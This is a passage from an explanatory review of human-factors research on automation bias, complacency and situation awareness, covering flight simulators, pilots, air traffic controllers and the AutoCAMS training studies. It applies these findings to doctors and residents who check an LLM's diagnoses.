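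Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. The main task was to use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. Meanwhile, the student had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. A gauge in the red returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked too late missed the event.

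Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. It failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others, which made it 94% reliable in each respect. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. At the end of the session, every aided student still remembered that the instruments were accurate.

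| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of 6 works out to 59%.) Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

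The aided students had time to look at their gauges. The unaided students had the same joystick task, performed it about equally well and still noticed almost all of the six events. So the contradicting evidence was accessible, which Jovchevski and colleagues require before calling an error automation bias. The aided students did not seem to use the attention they saved for anything else, since their tracking was no better and they rated the work as equally difficult.

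The aid still improved the total score, so a manager who counted only correct responses would want to install it. But the students added very little to the aid's own performance. They averaged 88.67 with it, while someone who obeyed it every time without looking at a gauge would have scored 88.

Whether the aid was worth having depends on which events matter most. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events than students without it, but to about 6 fewer of the 12 events where it failed. If each of those 12 events were about twice as important as an ordinary one, the students would have done better without the aid. The exact ratio is uncertain because the experimenters scored the events differently: pressing any button counted as noticing one of the six unannounced events, while an ordinary event required the right button.

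### Over-relying on an aid they underrated

The students made these errors even though they underrated the aid. After the session, they estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions had been correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. In Lee and See's terms, they trusted its performance less than it deserved but still over-relied on it. A supervisor who hears a resident say that the LLM is wrong "about one time in five" therefore can't safely conclude that she checks its answers, because these students held roughly that opinion of their aid and did not check it.

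Beliefs about the aid helped explain why some students made more errors than others. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. One sentence in the report states the opposite, but the report's table of correlations supports this reading. Students who believed the aid made their responses more accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds (0.44 and 0.59).

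The strongest correlation, 0.66, was between commission errors and students' agreement that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. That fits the diffused-responsibility explanation of automation bias. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so their behaviour may have shaped their answers. A student who followed the aid throughout would have caught few of its mistakes and might have rated it highly for that reason.

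### Pilots who shut down an engine

Professional pilots, like students with a few minutes of practice, can follow a wrong aid. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested flight crews in a simulated emergency that required an engine shutdown. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used one of two electronic versions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots who used it did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The trade publication Aviation Today reports the 75% as a share of crews rather than of individual pilots.

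The computer's authority may be only part of the explanation. Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked through the steps from memory with crews who read them from a checklist. They concluded that making the procedure more automatic discouraged crews from gathering information, whether they relied on a machine or on their own memory. A resident who has memorised the steps for treating a heart attack could skip the second blood pressure reading even without using an LLM.

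In a later experiment, pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire. During one flight, the alerting system gave a false engine fire alert, and according to Aviation Today, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

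The pilots may have believed they had followed this rule. In their 1998 paper on the experiment, Mosier's group described a "phantom memory", in which pilots recalled supporting signs of fire that had never appeared. A trainee could make the same mistake when asked whether she checked the evidence.

### Did they fail to look, or look and disregard what they saw?

The simulator recorded which buttons the students pressed but not which gauges they looked at. A student who followed a wrong instruction from the aid might never have looked at the gauge that contradicted it, or might have seen the reading and trusted the aid anyway. Better displays or a habit of checking could help in the first case, but in the second the student needs a reason to believe the gauge over the aid.

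Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed readers both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft after a loud bang. The computer recommended turning off engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, as the scenarios varied the reliability of each source (90%, 80% or 50%, in every combination) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

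The students did not favour the computer here, which suggests that people do not generally discount gauges. Their average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Most chose whichever source was more reliable, whether the airport was near or far. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look for other information before they act.

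The average could have hidden a group of students who always preferred the computer. Individual scores in the aircraft scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as evidence that some students systematically favoured one source. But a mild preference, used only to break ties, would produce the same clusters. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were equally reliable in the other six. A student who always picked the more reliable source would follow the computer 12 times and score +0.33 if they sided with it in every tie, or score −0.33 if they sided with the gauges in every tie.

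These results support the "failure to look" explanation, but the judgement was much easier in the scenarios than in the simulator. The students had no joystick to attend to, and the question gave the exact reliability of each source. Few doctors know such figures for either an LLM or their own judgement. The experiment with pathology experts also showed that people sometimes set aside evidence they already have, particularly when that evidence is their own uncertain judgement rather than a gauge of known accuracy.

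### A preference for doing something

Students may also have made commission errors because they preferred doing something to doing nothing. In the simulator, the aid usually recommended an action, while the gauges indicated that students should take either no action or a different one.

In the nuclear scenario, 61 students decided whether to shut down a reactor that might be overheating. For half of them, the computer reported the fault and the gauges showed nothing wrong, and for the others it was the reverse. The source of the warning made almost no difference, as their average scores correspond to shutting the reactor down about 68% of the time when the computer reported the fault and 69% when the gauges did. The preference for shutting down was stronger when an overheated reactor could release radiation.

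Skitka treats this as a bias because people often acted on the less reliable source. It can be good judgement, though. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If a fault was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still about 31%:

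(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

Most people would accept a few hours without electricity to avoid a 31% chance of a radiation leak. The students in the car scenario also seemed to weigh the costs, since they tended to pull over at a warning in a safe neighbourhood but showed no such preference in a dangerous one.

A preference for action might partly explain how pilots responded to the false fire alert, since ignoring a real fire could have been catastrophic. It explains the wrong-engine result less easily, because pilots had to choose between two engines, and those with paper checklists made the mistake far less often in the same emergency.

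### What reduced the errors

Skitka tested several remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons while the co-pilot helped watch the displays. The co-pilot also worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

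Before the flights, a third of the crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another third that they must. The rest received a briefing on automation bias, which explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and told them to check every instruction. For half the crews in each group, the screen showed the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions.

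Only the briefing reduced commission errors. Crews who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews told that they could check and 3.31 for crews told that they must. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second crew member made a significant difference. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article in 2000. The participants in both accounts were students.

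The briefing may have worked better than the order to check because it gave students a reason to check and described the particular mistake of obeying an instruction that the gauges contradict. Even after the briefing, though, crews followed 43% of the wrong instructions. It is less clear why the briefing didn't reduce omission errors. A likely reason is that an unannounced event doesn't prompt students to check at a definite moment, as a wrong instruction does. They had to keep scanning the gauges when nothing seemed to be happening, and a short talk may not be enough to establish that habit.

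It is more surprising that a second crew member made no detectable difference. On average, crews missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people watched independently and each missed that share, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each size, a small benefit could easily have gone undetected, but probably not one that large.

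Part of the reason may be that the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, as a real colleague often is with other work. Skitka also points to "social loafing", the drop in effort on shared tasks. In a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A senior doctor who reviews a resident's diagnosis has a role similar to the second crew member's, and the review will add little protection if both doctors start from the LLM's answer.

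Accountability showed more promise. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel studies with students and commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This does not show that accountability caused the difference, since careful people may both feel more accountable and check more.

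In another experiment with students, published in 2000, Skitka's group held participants accountable for different goals. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. It may therefore matter what supervisors hold trainees accountable for. A resident who has to explain her diagnoses has more reason to spend time checking them than one who is accountable only for how many patients she sees.

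### How far the results apply to professionals

Despite their experience, professional pilots followed the wrong checklist and shut down an engine after a false alert. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Pilots who fly for years with systems that rarely fail might learn that scanning the instruments is seldom worth the effort, although the study did not establish this as the cause. Supervisors should therefore not assume that trainees will outgrow these errors.

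The exact error rates may not hold in real cockpits. The students' aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, far more often than a working cockpit system would, and no lives were at stake. Experiments on attention and complacency have found that how often automation fails affects how closely people watch it. The pilots' results come from a few staged emergencies, so they show that professionals can make these errors but not how often they do so on ordinary flights.

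There is even less evidence on remedies for professionals. Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA in which pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias, but it included no pilots flying alone, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped. Skitka told Aviation Today that the most immediate step available was to point out potential errors during training. The evidence for this was the briefing experiment with students, who flew directly after the briefing. The experiment did not test whether they would still remember to check a month later.

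## Monitoring experiments: how people lose track of what automation is doing

None of Skitka's remedies helped students notice events that the aid failed to announce. To catch such an event, a person has to keep track of what is happening without being prompted. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness, and since the 1980s they have studied how automation weakens it.

### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

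The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. A person perceives the relevant elements of the surroundings (level 1), understands what they mean (level 2) and projects what they will do in the near future (level 3).

In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed during its approach to Strasbourg. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, suggests that the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended. If this is what happened, perception would have meant noticing which mode the autopilot was in, comprehension would have meant understanding what the number they had entered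 meant in that mode, and projection would have meant seeing that the aircraft would reach the ground long before the runway.

For the resident with the chest pain patient, perception is noticing that the blood pressure is much lower in one arm. Comprehension is understanding that this points to a torn aorta. Projection is anticipating what a blood thinner would do to a patient with a tear. If she fails at any level, she orders the drug, so an observer can't tell from the order which level failed.

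### How researchers measure awareness

The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about all three levels. A pilot might have to give the current altitude, say whether there is enough fuel for the planned route, and predict which aircraft will come too close. The experimenter then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation.

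One objection is that the test rewards memory. A good pilot may forget a fuel reading because she knows where to find it. The Situation Present Assessment Method, a rival technique, leaves the displays on and measures how quickly people answer. Someone who is following events should know where to look and answer faster.

Self-rating is cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had to give and how well they understood what was going on. The score is:

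awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

A pilot who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. The weakness is that people can't report what they have failed to notice. A pilot who has misread the autopilot's mode may feel that he understands everything.

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes her earlier analysis of 37 studies, in which self-rated awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. It also cites a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which about 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, although 45% reported more complacency. Both reports could be true, since a driver freed from steering can look around more at some moments and lose focus at others. But a driver who cannot tell these moments apart will not know when to watch more closely. A supervisor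 who asks a resident whether she is "on top of" a case is also relying on self-rated awareness, which is a poor guide to actual awareness.

### Taking over after the aid fails

When automation fails, someone who has been watching it often takes over slowly or badly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and Endsley and Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task in which people chose routes for a car. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped them to different degrees:

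- some participants chose every route themselves
- some received a recommendation and then chose
- some had the system choose, but it needed their consent to act
- some had the system act unless they vetoed its choice
- some had no say while the system chose and acted

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to make the decisions alone. Participants who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand all along. Their awareness scores were also lower, but only for comprehension, meaning that they perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the journey. The loss was smaller among people who had kept some control.

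Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. That fits the pattern of scores, because a person who has to choose a route must work out what each fact implies, while a person who watches the automation choose can read the same facts without doing so. The result is directly relevant to doctors who review an AI's diagnosis, though the clearest effect in the experiment was on decision speed, and slower decisions may still be good.

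Later work complicates the advice to keep people involved by showing that it matters which part of the work they keep, as well as how much. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a control task while a computer took over different parts of it. People recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions. But they were more aware of the situation when the computer selected among the options, perhaps because this left them more time to watch. Performance was worse when people and the computer generated the options together than when either did so alone.

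Endsley has summed up three decades of such studies as an "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Wickens describes a related pattern, in which more automation improves results on routine work but worsens them when the automation fails. He calls it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. But Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that this trade-off did not appear when licensed nuclear operators worked in a realistic control-room simulator. Knowing their plant well and working in crews may have protected those operators, and a trainee working alone with an LLM has neither advantage.

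### Constant and variable reliability

Complacency experiments count the automation failures that people catch, whereas awareness tests record what people know at a given moment. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic example. Forty people took part in two experiments, each with four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants had to step in whenever the routine missed a malfunction.

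For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 87.5% of malfunctions) or low (56.25%). For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. Participants whose routine had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes, so a short trial of a new system might not reveal it.

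Participants detected malfunctions poorly when the routine's reliability was constant, whether high or low, even though the low-reliability routine missed almost half of all malfunctions and gave them plenty of reason to watch it. Changes in the routine's behaviour, rather than the number of failures, seem to have kept the other participants alert.

A person and a less reliable routine could together catch more malfunctions than a person and a more reliable one. Suppose the detection rates of 33% and 82% held for each version of the routine. The constantly reliable routine missed 12.5% of malfunctions, and a person would catch a third of those, for a combined total of about 92%. The variable routine missed about 28% on average, but a person would catch 82% of those, for a combined total of about 95%.

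In the other experiment, monitoring the gauges was the participants' only task, and they caught nearly all of the failures whether or not reliability varied. So people missed failures when they had other work competing for their attention, as residents on a busy shift normally do, and not simply because the machine was reliable.

All of these participants saw the automation fail repeatedly, whereas a good clinical AI might go weeks without a noticeable mistake. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would notice a single failure in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss it if they had several tasks, and also if it came near the end of the session rather than near the beginning. This resembles the first-failure effect, the tendency to miss the first error of a system that has been right until then.

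This happens to professionals too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close together. When the aid failed to flag such a conflict, controllers were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the aid. Recordings of their eye movements showed that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often, which is evidence that Skitka's simulator could not provide.

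However, people's attention can lapse even when they are looking in the right place. In a 1997 experiment, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking, and participants still missed failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. It reports that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is a little too pessimistic if "prevent" means "reduce", since Skitka's briefing reduced commission errors.

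### Can it be sensible not to check?

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that none of these detection rates proves complacency. Checking takes time from other work, and the more reliable a system is, the less often anyone should check it. Someone who checks at the right rate will still miss some failures. If a gauge shows each fault for 10 seconds and the best policy is to look every 20 seconds, a person who follows that policy will catch only half of the faults.

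The same reasoning applies to a resident checking an AI's answers. Suppose each check takes a minute and catches nine errors in ten. If the AI is wrong once in 50 cases, she will spend about 56 minutes for each error she catches. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, she will spend more than 18 hours. That could be too much time to catch a wording error in a routine letter, but still worthwhile to catch an error involving a potentially lethal drug.

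Moray proposed working out an optimal checking rate and calling people complacent only if they check less often than that. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* found that the optimal strategy in its task was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so high reliability did not justify checking less often.

Hospitals rarely have such a benchmark, because they would need to know how often the AI errs on each kind of case, how serious each error is and what else the doctor could have done with the time.

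### Are these concepts scientific?

A more radical criticism is that complacency and situation awareness explain nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea presented as a scientific concept. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking the concept into parts that researchers can measure, that no result could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They would rather study what people do than infer states of mind.

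Dekker's *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) cites John Flach's warning about circular explanations, in which an investigator says a pilot lost awareness because he was complacent, and then offers the lost awareness as proof of the complacency. Blaming an accident on lost awareness can also have legal consequences. In 2013 a Canadian court convicted a ship's officer after prosecutors argued that he had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness.

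In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust against the original criticism. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and self-report, that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that evidence could count against them. According to the National Academies, Endsley has since found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance.

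The design of particular experiments answers this criticism better than the number of studies does, since researchers who believe in a concept will keep producing measurements of it. Endsley and Kiris could have found that automation left comprehension intact, which would have counted against their theory. Metzger and Parasuraman measured eye movements separately from missed conflicts, so the link they found between the two was not circular. The criticism does hold against an accident report or a trainee's evaluation whose only evidence of complacency is the miss itself.

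*Broken components versus broken systems*, another response to Dekker, accepts part of his case and argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. On this view, an investigator should ask how information moved between people, displays and records before asking what each person was aware of. Endsley disagrees that awareness can reside in a display or a report, because these are not aware of anything. In a hospital, the two positions lead to much the same investigation. If a nurse records unequal blood pressures on a chart that the resident never opens, investigators have to find out both why the chart did not reach the resident and why the resident did not look at it.

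### A supervisor who watches a trainee work with AI

People in the experiments above watched a machine directly, whereas a senior doctor watches a resident who is watching an LLM. Those experiments did not include anyone in the senior doctor's position, so what follows applies the theory to a case it has not been tested on.

An LLM mainly supplies comprehension, by turning a list of symptoms into a diagnosis. It can also supply projection, by listing the complications to expect. It supplies little perception, because it has only the facts that somebody has typed in or recorded, so the resident still has to examine the patient herself and notice anything those facts leave out.

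She cannot do that well after leaving comprehension to the AI, because what a doctor looks for depends on what she thinks may be wrong. A resident who has already accepted a diagnosis of heart attack, for example, may not measure the blood pressure in both arms, as she would if she suspected a torn aorta. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* describes how people anchor on the AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it. She also has to do some of the projection herself, especially by asking what the treatment would do to the patient if the diagnosis were wrong.

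Monitoring automation takes knowledge that a trainee may not have. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who monitor automation cannot be unskilled, because they would not know what they were looking at or for. Bainbridge was writing about industrial control, but her point poses an even bigger problem for medical training, where the person monitoring is there to learn the skill that monitoring requires.

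In Endsley's later terms, the supervisor needs three kinds of awareness. Taskwork awareness concerns the patient. Agent awareness concerns the AI, including what information it had and how well it handles this kind of case. Teamwork awareness concerns who is doing what, such as whether the resident or the LLM ruled out a torn aorta, or whether each left it to the other. A final note that reads "heart attack, start blood thinner" gives the supervisor a conclusion about the patient but almost nothing about the AI or who did what. It also does not show which findings the resident noticed, whether she could explain them, or what she expects to happen next.

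The supervisor reading that note is also in much the same position as the participants who watched the expert system choose their routes. He may take in every fact without understanding what they imply together. If the patient then collapses, he has to work out the case for himself when he has the least time to do it.

Better displays could show some of what the note leaves out. Endsley recommends that an AI show what information it has taken in, how it interprets that information and how confident it is. If an LLM listed the findings behind its diagnosis, the resident or her supervisor could see that the blood pressure from the second arm was missing. Two reviews that Endsley cites found that such transparency improves situation awareness and reduces out-of-the-loop problems. Endsley also warns that people making decisions in real time may not have time to read long explanations, so a short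 list of inputs would probably help a busy ward more than a page of reasoning.

A supervisor can also borrow the method of the frozen simulation. Before they look at the screen together, he could ask the resident what the pressure was in each arm, what the difference suggests, and what she would expect to see within the hour if the diagnosis were wrong. He can check her answers against the patient, so these questions are more informative than asking whether she feels confident. Asking about the second arm is also likely to prompt her to measure it, which would contaminate an experiment but could save the patient on a ward.

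## Training operators with planned automation failures

Skitka told students in a briefing that their aid could fail. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology went further and made an aid fail during training, so that people encountered its mistakes before the test. They also recorded what each person checked.

### A simulation that records every check

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft cabin's life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within set limits, but occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid called AFIRA then sounds an alarm, displays a diagnosis and, in most versions, lists the steps for dealing with the fault. The operator must decide whether the diagnosis is right, order a repair and control the faulty part by hand during the 60-second repair. Meanwhile,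 the operator records the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicks on an icon that appears at random times.

The simulation hides the tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm or contradict AFIRA's diagnosis. Clicking on one reveals it for ten seconds, and the software logs the click. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needs in order to verify each diagnosis, so they could calculate a score:

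verification score = required readings that the operator opened ÷ all required readings

An operator who opens three of four required readings scores 0.75. The score does not depend on whether AFIRA was right, so someone who accepts a correct diagnosis without opening any of the readings scores 0 even though the repair succeeds. Researchers can therefore measure complacency while the aid is working and see whether it predicts errors when the aid fails, which avoids the circular reasoning that Dekker and Flach criticised. In the chest pain case, the required set would include the blood pressure in both arms, so a resident who skipped the second arm would lose marks even if her patient really was having a heart attack.

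The score is accurate only if the list of required readings is. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguished readings that were necessary to verify a diagnosis from those that were only relevant. Over three 40-minute blocks with a reliable aid, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. A score based on every relevant reading would have made them look increasingly complacent, when they were mostly learning what they could safely skip.

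### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first of these training experiments in 2008, with 24 participants. Both groups heard that AFIRA could fail, and one also received wrong diagnoses from it during training. That group checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly in the test that followed. The practice reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. When AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis after a period of working properly, 21% of the participants followed it. According to Manzey and colleagues, these participants had generally checked less all along.

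Warnings alone also have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings made people less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions about tissue samples, but people who used the AI still made more errors than people who didn't.

Participants who had practiced with wrong diagnoses checked more after an alarm, but they did not look at the readings more often while AFIRA was reporting nothing wrong. They seemed to have learned to question its diagnoses, but not to consider that it might miss a fault.

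### Practice with missed alarms

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested the reverse case, in which AFIRA's diagnoses were always right during training but its alarm sometimes failed. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, the experimenters introduced AFIRA, warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

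For half the students, AFIRA then missed two of the ten faults in training. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how they had done, so they could not overlook AFIRA's failures. For the other half, AFIRA caught all ten faults. Everyone then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. AFIRA missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth and handled the rest correctly.

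Students who had practised with missed alarms kept a closer watch during quiet periods, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 among students who had only been warned. When AFIRA missed its first fault in the test, 18% of the students who had practised failed to respond in time, compared with 80% of the other group. The groups were very small (the percentages fit 2 of 11 people and 8 of 10), so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

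By the second missed alarm, the gap had almost closed, with 18% of one group and 22% of the other failing to respond. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from the training. The benefit of the training was that students could learn this during practice, where a missed fault did no harm.

Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from following a wrong diagnosis. Students with and without this practice opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting AFIRA's diagnoses. When AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis, 17 of the 23 students followed it, split almost equally between the two groups. By then, AFIRA had missed four faults for the students with practice and two for the others, but none of them had seen it name the wrong fault.

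Bahner and colleagues interpret this as high specificity in Lee and See's sense, since the students doubted the alarm but not the diagnoses. Specificity is usually desirable, because an unreliable alarm is not in itself a reason to doubt a diagnosis. But it means a course has to include failures of every function that matters. A resident who has practised catching an LLM's wrong diagnoses may be no better at noticing when prescribing software fails to flag a dangerous pair of drugs.

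How much the students checked early on predicted who would later follow the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, when AFIRA was always right, students who later caught its error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

### Is the first failure special?

The fall from 80% to 22% among the warned students is a clear example of the first-failure effect. Manzey and colleagues found another in an experiment with 56 engineering students. AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis after at least 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students using it followed the advice. Only one of the 14 students working without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a similar pattern with AI. People's performance fell sharply when the quality of the assistance dropped partway through a task,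 then partly recovered.

If the effect comes from growing confidence in a perfect record, a longer record should make it worse. Manzey and colleagues tested this with 88 more students, whose aid gave a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Among students who had not seen the aid fail before, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after the short run and 3 of 22 after the long one. The difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that a longer run of correct diagnoses makes students more likely to follow a wrong one.

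Seeing one automation failure does not make people alert to every later one. In the gauge-monitoring experiments of 1993, participants whose automation had constant reliability kept missing its failures even after seeing many of them. The Berlin students who followed the wrong diagnosis had also seen AFIRA fail, though in a different way. "First failure" therefore needs to mean the first failure of a particular kind, and even then the effect varies. The share of people who followed AFIRA's first wrong diagnosis ranged from 14% to 74% across groups using versions of the same simulation.

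Skill may explain some of that range. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), which gives a fuller account of the procedure, reports that all 88 students had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand before they could take part. These students' error rates were among the lowest. People who can confidently diagnose a fault on their own may be harder to mislead, but none of these experiments varied skill to test this.

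### Checking every reading and still missing the error

In the experiment with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error had spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed the diagnosis kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who followed it were "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that they carried out the checks but no longer paid attention to the results.

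To test this idea, the researchers stopped the simulation for the 88 students as soon as each had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted it:

- six had not opened all the necessary readings
- four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed
- one knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason

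Three of the four who could not report the readings remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which AFIRA's diagnosis implied, but they had seen a much lower flow. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 had trouble recalling what they had checked.

These false memories resemble those of the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that never appeared. The students answered the questions after making their decision, so some may have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit their choice. But the unchanged pace in the other experiment suggests that inattention was at least part of the cause.

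Such students fit neither of the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, because they looked at the evidence and did not knowingly disregard it. The verification score is also flawed here, because it gives full marks for opening a reading whether or not the person takes it in. A resident could measure the blood pressure in both arms, enter both numbers in the chart and still not notice that they differ. Asking her to explain what the two numbers mean together would test more than asking whether she measured them.

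### How long one bad experience lasts

Reichenbach and colleagues describe reliance as the result of two opposing feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises trust and makes checking seem less necessary. If the operator then skips a check, usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages more skipping. A failure has a much stronger effect in the opposite direction, lowering trust and increasing checking.

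The experiment with 88 students partly supports this account. AFIRA gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and in the longer sessions their trust in it fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high even as their trust returned, so a supervisor who relied on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the early failure had faded. These students opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no early failure. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to verify a diagnosis.

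Overall, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 without one. Manzey and colleagues treat this as evidence that experience of failure protects people, and that its effect on behaviour lasts. But nearly all of the difference came from the short sessions:

| Failure met beforehand | Failure in the test | Errors with this experience | Errors without it |
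|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed alarms | First missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Two missed alarms | Second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Two missed alarms | Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| One wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| One wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

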